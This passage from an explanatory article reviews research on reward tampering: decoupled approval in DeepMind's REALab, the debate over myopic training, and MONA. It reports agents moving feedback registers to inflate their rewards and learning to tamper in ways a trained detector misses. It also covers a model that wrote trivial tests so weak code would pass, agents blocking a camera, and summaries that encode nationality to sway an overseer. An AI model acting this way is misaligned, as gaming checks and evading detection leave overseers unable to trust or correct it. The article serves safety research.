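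But the supervisor must know the task well. The theory assumes that choosing the action with the highest approval at each step also produces the highest true return, so the supervisor has to foresee the consequences of every action. Decoupling makes this harder, because the supervisor must judge actions that the agent never carries out. A person who watches a robot drop a cup can easily disapprove, but may not know whether a different grip would have held. Uesato and colleagues suggest using the agent to help the supervisor. They also expect approval to be easier to give for larger actions, such as a destination for a robot, than for individual motor commands. However, a single larger action may set off a long series of steps that includes tampering.

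Even a well-informed supervisor must decide what to assume about the agent's later actions when scoring the current one. The simulated supervisor in DeepMind's experiments rates an action roughly by the return it would bring if the agent acted optimally afterwards. A short cut along a cliff edge would therefore score well, even if the agent were clumsy and would fall off. Ideally the scores would reflect what the agent would actually do next, but the supervisor would then have to change them as the agent learned, which people may find unnatural.

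### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo, a co-author of both DeepMind papers, argued in 2020 that the case for myopic training was weak. His main practical objection was that it needs a supervisor who can predict the outcome of each action, whereas in ordinary RL the supervisor only has to recognise a good outcome and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, learned from a simple rule for who had won. Ngo estimated that it would have been delayed by years or decades if people had first needed to understand the merits of each move.

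Ngo also doubted that the cost bought much safety. For any approval function M, there is a reward function that makes M the best possible estimate of long-term return:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the next action a′. An ordinary agent trained on R and a myopic agent trained on M should therefore learn the same behaviour, and both may need to make long-term plans to do well. Ngo accepted that this equivalence does not hold if the agent can influence its training. A myopic agent might then learn to tamper where it could, but it would not seek out opportunities to do so.

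Ngo replied that agents would be very unlikely to stumble on a way to alter their training code if designers took basic precautions. In Ngo's view, an agent that did alter it would already have known what it was doing, so the real task was to prevent that intention from forming. The coding agents described earlier make the assumption about access look optimistic, but o3's answers to METR fit the claim about intention.

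Ngo worried more about manipulation of people. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and an accurate enough prediction would contain the propaganda. This might sway the supervisor to score the paragraph more highly. Ngo argued that a supervisor who can't predict in such detail also can't train an agent to do difficult long-term work.

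In the comments, Shah agreed that approval is harder to give than reward and that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. But Shah argued that a small mistake in a reward function can encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas a small mistake in approval probably won't. In the boat-racing game described earlier, a person scoring each action would not have approved of going round in circles. Ngo countered that an attentive supervisor could penalise the same behaviour through rewards. They still disagreed, mainly about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, especially if AI assistance made the supervisor more capable than the agent.

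Shah suggested making approval easier to give by having the supervisor watch the whole episode and then score each action. Ngo pointed out that the agent's later actions could then manipulate the scores for its earlier ones, which brings back the incentive to plan manipulation over several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later supported Ngo's point with experiments in *MONA*, finding that reward hacking over several steps can return when approval depends on observed outcomes.

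### What removing an incentive leaves open

An agent with no incentive to tamper may still do so by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats decoupled approval as one of several methods that stop an agent from using a vulnerable part of the world as a means to an end. The paper notes that these methods are safe only if that part of the world is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. In the paper's simulation of a content recommender, users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to shift users' preferences slowed this drift, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

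Shah raised a related problem, which is that tampering could do irreversible harm. Decoupled approval works by not reinforcing tampering after the agent has tried it. REALab resets the blocks after each episode, so the agent can try tampering and recover. If a single act permanently replaced the reward program, withholding reinforcement afterward would be too late. Shah thought the method might do better with future systems that reason about their actions in advance, since a system with no reason to tamper might never try.

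That hope depends on what a trained network learns, which the proofs don't establish. The result about DA-PG's average update holds for a neural network in any given state. But a network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update that improves its behaviour in one may worsen it in another. A training signal that ignores the future also doesn't guarantee that the network will ignore it. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition for this reason. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could still have incentives to tamper if well-designed checks prevented all tampering during training. They propose linear function approximation, which is much simpler than a neural network, as a starting point for the theory.

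## What the experiments found, and what later work adds

The proofs don't establish what a neural network will learn, so Uesato and colleagues also trained deep RL agents in REALab. Most of their experiments used a task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 points is behind a locked door. The door opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

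### The agents and their supervisor

The standard RL agent is R2D2, a Q-learning agent with memory, which tries to maximise the discounted reward it reads from a register. A "non-embedded" agent does the same task but gets its true rewards directly from the simulator. It gains nothing by moving a register, so its results indicate how often a competent agent moves one by accident and how high a return the task allows.

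A program plays the supervisor. It uses the Q-network that the non-embedded agent learned, which estimates the true return that each action leads to. Its approval for a query k is

δ(s, k) = Q(s, k) − (the average of Q(s, ·) over all actions)

An action gets a positive score if it is better than the average available action. The signal does not penalise tampering as such. Four agents learn from it myopically. Approval QL and Approval PG always request feedback on the action they are taking, while DA-QL and DA-PG request it on a separately drawn action. The two policy-gradient (PG) agents use PPO, a popular algorithm of that type.

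Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. The approval scores of two actions may differ by much less than 10, so this rule could miss some tampering large enough to affect an approval agent.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Non-embedded | 6% | 14.8 |
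| Approval QL | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the importance-sampling correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval PG | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |

The figures are averages over two seeds (training runs with different random numbers), measured over 5,000 episodes after training. The 78% is the least certain, because the standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20% across three seeds. Tampering made this agent's observed returns about 300 times larger than normal, which probably destabilised its training.

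### What myopia and decoupling each contribute

Most of the improvement in return came with myopic approval. Among the Q-learning agents, return rose from 1.0 to 9.5 with approval and then to 11.9 with decoupling. Among the policy-gradient agents, decoupling added only 0.3. Myopia explains only part of the gain from approval, because the approval agents learned from a network that had already mastered the task, while the standard agent had to work out from rewards which actions were useful.

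Decoupling had a clearer effect on tampering. If the non-embedded agent's 6% is a fair estimate of how often agents tamper by accident, Approval QL exceeded that rate by 20 percentage points and DA-QL by 6. For the policy-gradient agents, decoupling reduced the excess from 12 points to zero.

The agents' behaviour fits the theory. The standard agent went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The approval agent gathered apples until its route brought it near a register, threw the register to get a high score, and then returned to the task. It did not seek out registers, because walking towards one earned nothing on that step. The DA-QL agent passed the registers and kept collecting apples.

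The benefit of decoupling therefore depends on the layout. Uesato and colleagues note that myopic optimisation may be enough if every opportunity to tamper is far from the route a good agent would take. They doubt that this will hold for agents that choose larger actions, such as instructing another program.

DA-PG tampered no more often than the non-embedded agent, but DA-QL tampered twice as often as that agent. Shah suggested in the Alignment Newsletter that the DA-QL difference could be noise, which the published figures make unlikely but don't rule out. With 5,000 episodes, the sampling error on a rate of 12% is about half a percentage point, and Uesato and colleagues report that tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds. The six-point gap is larger than either, but two seeds are too few to establish how much results vary between seeds.

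Uesato and colleagues suggest that a neural network may make the importance-sampling correction less effective. The correction did seem to help, since tampering was higher without it. DA-QL may also have bumped into more registers simply because it was a clumsier agent, as its lower return suggests.

### Penalising detected tampering

Uesato and colleagues also tested standard RL with a penalty for any tampering that a neural network detected. They trained the detector on labelled episodes with and without tampering. They reduced the agent's reward according to the detector's estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 0.5.

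In advance checks, the detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard RL agent that had played no part in the detector's training. When the researchers added the detector to the non-embedded agent, accidental tampering fell from 6% to 2%, and the return barely changed.

But an agent trained against the detector with embedded feedback ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, with a return of 1.2. In 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off. The detector had been accurate on agents that had no reason to evade it. Once the penalty became part of training, the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed, because these were still highly rewarding.

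Uesato and colleagues conclude that detection works best alongside an algorithm with aligned incentives. The penalty then discourages the tampering that the detector recognises, and the algorithm does not reinforce the tampering that it misses. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. If the agent is trained against the detector and the alarms stop partway through, the designers may think that the agent has stopped tampering when it has only learned to avoid detection.

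### Other tasks and other kinds of feedback

In a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the agent collects rewarding objects and avoids harmful ones. This time, the researchers trained the supervisor's Q-network with a penalty for tampering, calculated from the true and observed rewards. Standard RL agents tampered in 68% of episodes. All the approval agents, with or without decoupling, tampered in only 1% to 3%, so decoupling showed no advantage in preventing tampering. Its effect on return was mixed. DA-QL scored 13.4 against 10.0 for Approval QL, whose return varied unusually widely between seeds, while DA-PG scored 13.7 against 14.4 for Approval PG.

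Uesato and colleagues report that tampering-agnostic supervisors often tampered on Seek-Avoid, as did agents trained on their approval. They don't break this down by algorithm, but even a perfect decoupled agent would learn to take the route its supervisor prefers, including one that runs through a register.

The researchers also generated 1,000 random tabular problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. An agent succeeded if it earned more than 80% of the true return of the supervisor, a Q-learning agent trained without corruption. DA-PG succeeded in 100% of the problems and Approval PG in 35%. On average, Approval PG received higher observed approval than DA-PG but lower true approval. The result supports the theory in problems larger than the two-action example. However, the corruption appears to have depended only on the state, as the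 proofs assume, so the experiment does not test the theory where that assumption fails.

Agents that learned by imitation did worse with embedded feedback, which passes through registers, than with secure feedback. With secure feedback, two imitation agents each achieved a return of 14.0. The first learned only from episodes in which the demonstrator chose the actions. The second used DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner mostly chooses its own actions and the demonstrator indicates what it would have done. With embedded feedback, the DAgger agent's return fell to roughly half and the first agent's to a quarter. Kumar and colleagues describe the returns of an online imitation agent as only "somewhat worse", and saw no tampering by it.

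Uesato and colleagues mostly blame the way the registers encoded the demonstrations. Random movements often displaced a register, which added a constant to every later reading. For an approval agent, a constant adds noise but doesn't change which action is best. But the imitation agents received each demonstrated action as a number, so a shift of 2 would make an agent copy action 5 instead of action 3.

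### From simulated to human supervision

Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps, though many stopped improving much earlier. A person scoring one action per second without a break would need more than three years to score that many. Uesato and colleagues are hopeful about reducing the number, because earlier approval-based systems learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those systems did not face corrupted feedback, which makes a decoupled agent's updates noisier.

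The simulated supervisor also had an unrealistic advantage, because its scores came from an agent that had already mastered the task with secure rewards. A designer with such an agent would have little need to train another. This setup is reasonable for comparing incentives, since all four approval agents learn from the same source, but it provides no evidence about how accurately people can score actions they never see carried out.

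The experiments also don't test Shah's objection about irreversible harm, because REALab undoes all tampering at the end of each episode. Shah thought decoupled approval would probably cope with tampering that does only a little harm each time, because the agent would not repeat it often enough for the harm to build up.

Shah hoped that a system that reasons in advance might never try tampering. That hope matters more now that language models routinely plan before they act. But METR's tests of o3 suggest that removing the incentive to tamper from one stage of training may not be enough.

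### MONA: myopic approval without decoupling

Shah is also the senior author of the 2025 paper on MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. This Google DeepMind method keeps the myopic half of decoupled approval but always scores the action that the agent takes. An ordinary RL agent maximises its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent chooses the action a that maximises

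r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer may be a person or another AI, but must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to obtain an undeserved reward. For example, it might weaken a test and then submit work that passes only the weakened version. MONA gives the first step no credit for the reward the second step earns. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL using the same feedback for both, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

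In their test-writing task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on the fraction of those tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, ordinary RL had taught the model to write the same trivial test repeatedly. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its function returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a function that sorted the list.

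Ordinary RL therefore achieved the higher observed reward, but MONA did better on separate tests that the model had not written. The researchers ran each method with ten seeds. They had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected what the model explored.

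Camera Dropbox is closer to REALab. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then collect a reward for each of two boxes. Agents trained to look only one step ahead did the intended task, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the data Google DeepMind had released for neural-network agents. Ordinary RL had a hacking rate of 91.5%, compared with 0.0% for MONA, which did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

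This result also depends on a helpful overseer. The overseer's approval came from a policy trained on a reward that subtracted a point for a second box, so it already favoured the intended behaviour. In that respect, the experiment is more like Seek-Avoid than Unlock Door.

Farquhar and colleagues also started an agent with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the agent to stop, which shows that the method can remove an existing hack as well as keep an agent from discovering one. But the episodes also reset in this experiment, so Shah's objection still applies.

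### Where MONA and decoupled approval differ

MONA doesn't remove the incentive for single-step hacks. In a blog post about the MONA paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the model sometimes wrote code with a special case for each test. An agent can also gain by misleading its overseer about the action under review, a problem that decoupled approval partly addresses.

| | Decoupled approval | MONA |
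|---|---|---|
| Action scored | One drawn separately from the action taken | The action taken |
| Arranging a chance to tamper later | No incentive | No incentive |
| Inflating the current score | No incentive if corruption is additive and query-independent | Incentive remains |
| Main demand on the supervisor | Judging actions that the agent may never take | Judging actions without seeing their results |

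Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as similar to MONA but with stronger assumptions. Decoupled approval does need an assumption about corruption that MONA doesn't, but MONA relies on people being able to evaluate single actions more reliably than long plans, and on single-step hacks being less dangerous than multi-step ones. Designers using MONA must therefore keep each step small enough to judge, and they give up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

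Both methods also depend on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a task in which a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan using only its summary. The summary was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, but in the training data nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while income and expenses predicted it in only 70% of cases. The model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries when trained with ordinary RL, but not when trained with MONA, where it scored roughly as well as possible without that information.

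The researchers then changed the source of approval. A frozen model, which did not learn during training, made the loan decision from each summary, and the resulting reward served as approval for the summary. The agent was still myopic, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues call this use of simulated outcomes "conceptually related to decoupled approval". The supervisor in REALab did estimate how well an episode would go if a competent agent took over, but it had learned from true rewards, whereas the reward in the loan task was biased. The loan experiment therefore shows a risk of basing approval on outcomes that an agent can exploit, not that decoupling fails.

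In practice, some dependence on outcomes may be hard to avoid. In the comments on the blog post, a co-author recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, to prevent simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link. An action could then influence its own score, which decoupling is meant to prevent.

Heath replaced Camera Dropbox's ideal overseer with simple classifiers that learned to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It may have avoided hacking only because it had barely learned to do anything, since Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most configurations also used a single seed.

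### Decoupling and language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval on a language model. Africa and Ting (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, training Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks in which the models graded their own work. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without becoming correspondingly more accurate, especially when summarising text. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, although some overconfidence remained. The paper calls this separation "decoupling", but it removes the model's control over its reward, whereas decoupled approval is meant for cases where that control is unavoidable.

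Decoupled approval would be difficult to use in conversation, because asking a person to rate a reply can have the same effect as sending it. The person has to read a manipulative reply to score it, and may then be manipulated into scoring it highly. The corruption of the feedback would depend on the query, which violates the assumption behind the proofs.

Decoupled approval may be better suited to coding agents. A supervisor can judge a proposed command without running it. If the agent runs a different command that inflates the stored scores, the inflated score goes to the command it asked about. But a model may have learned to tamper before this training begins. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that in Anthropic's reward-tampering experiment, neither retraining the model on honest behaviour nor training it to be harmless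 eliminated the tampering.
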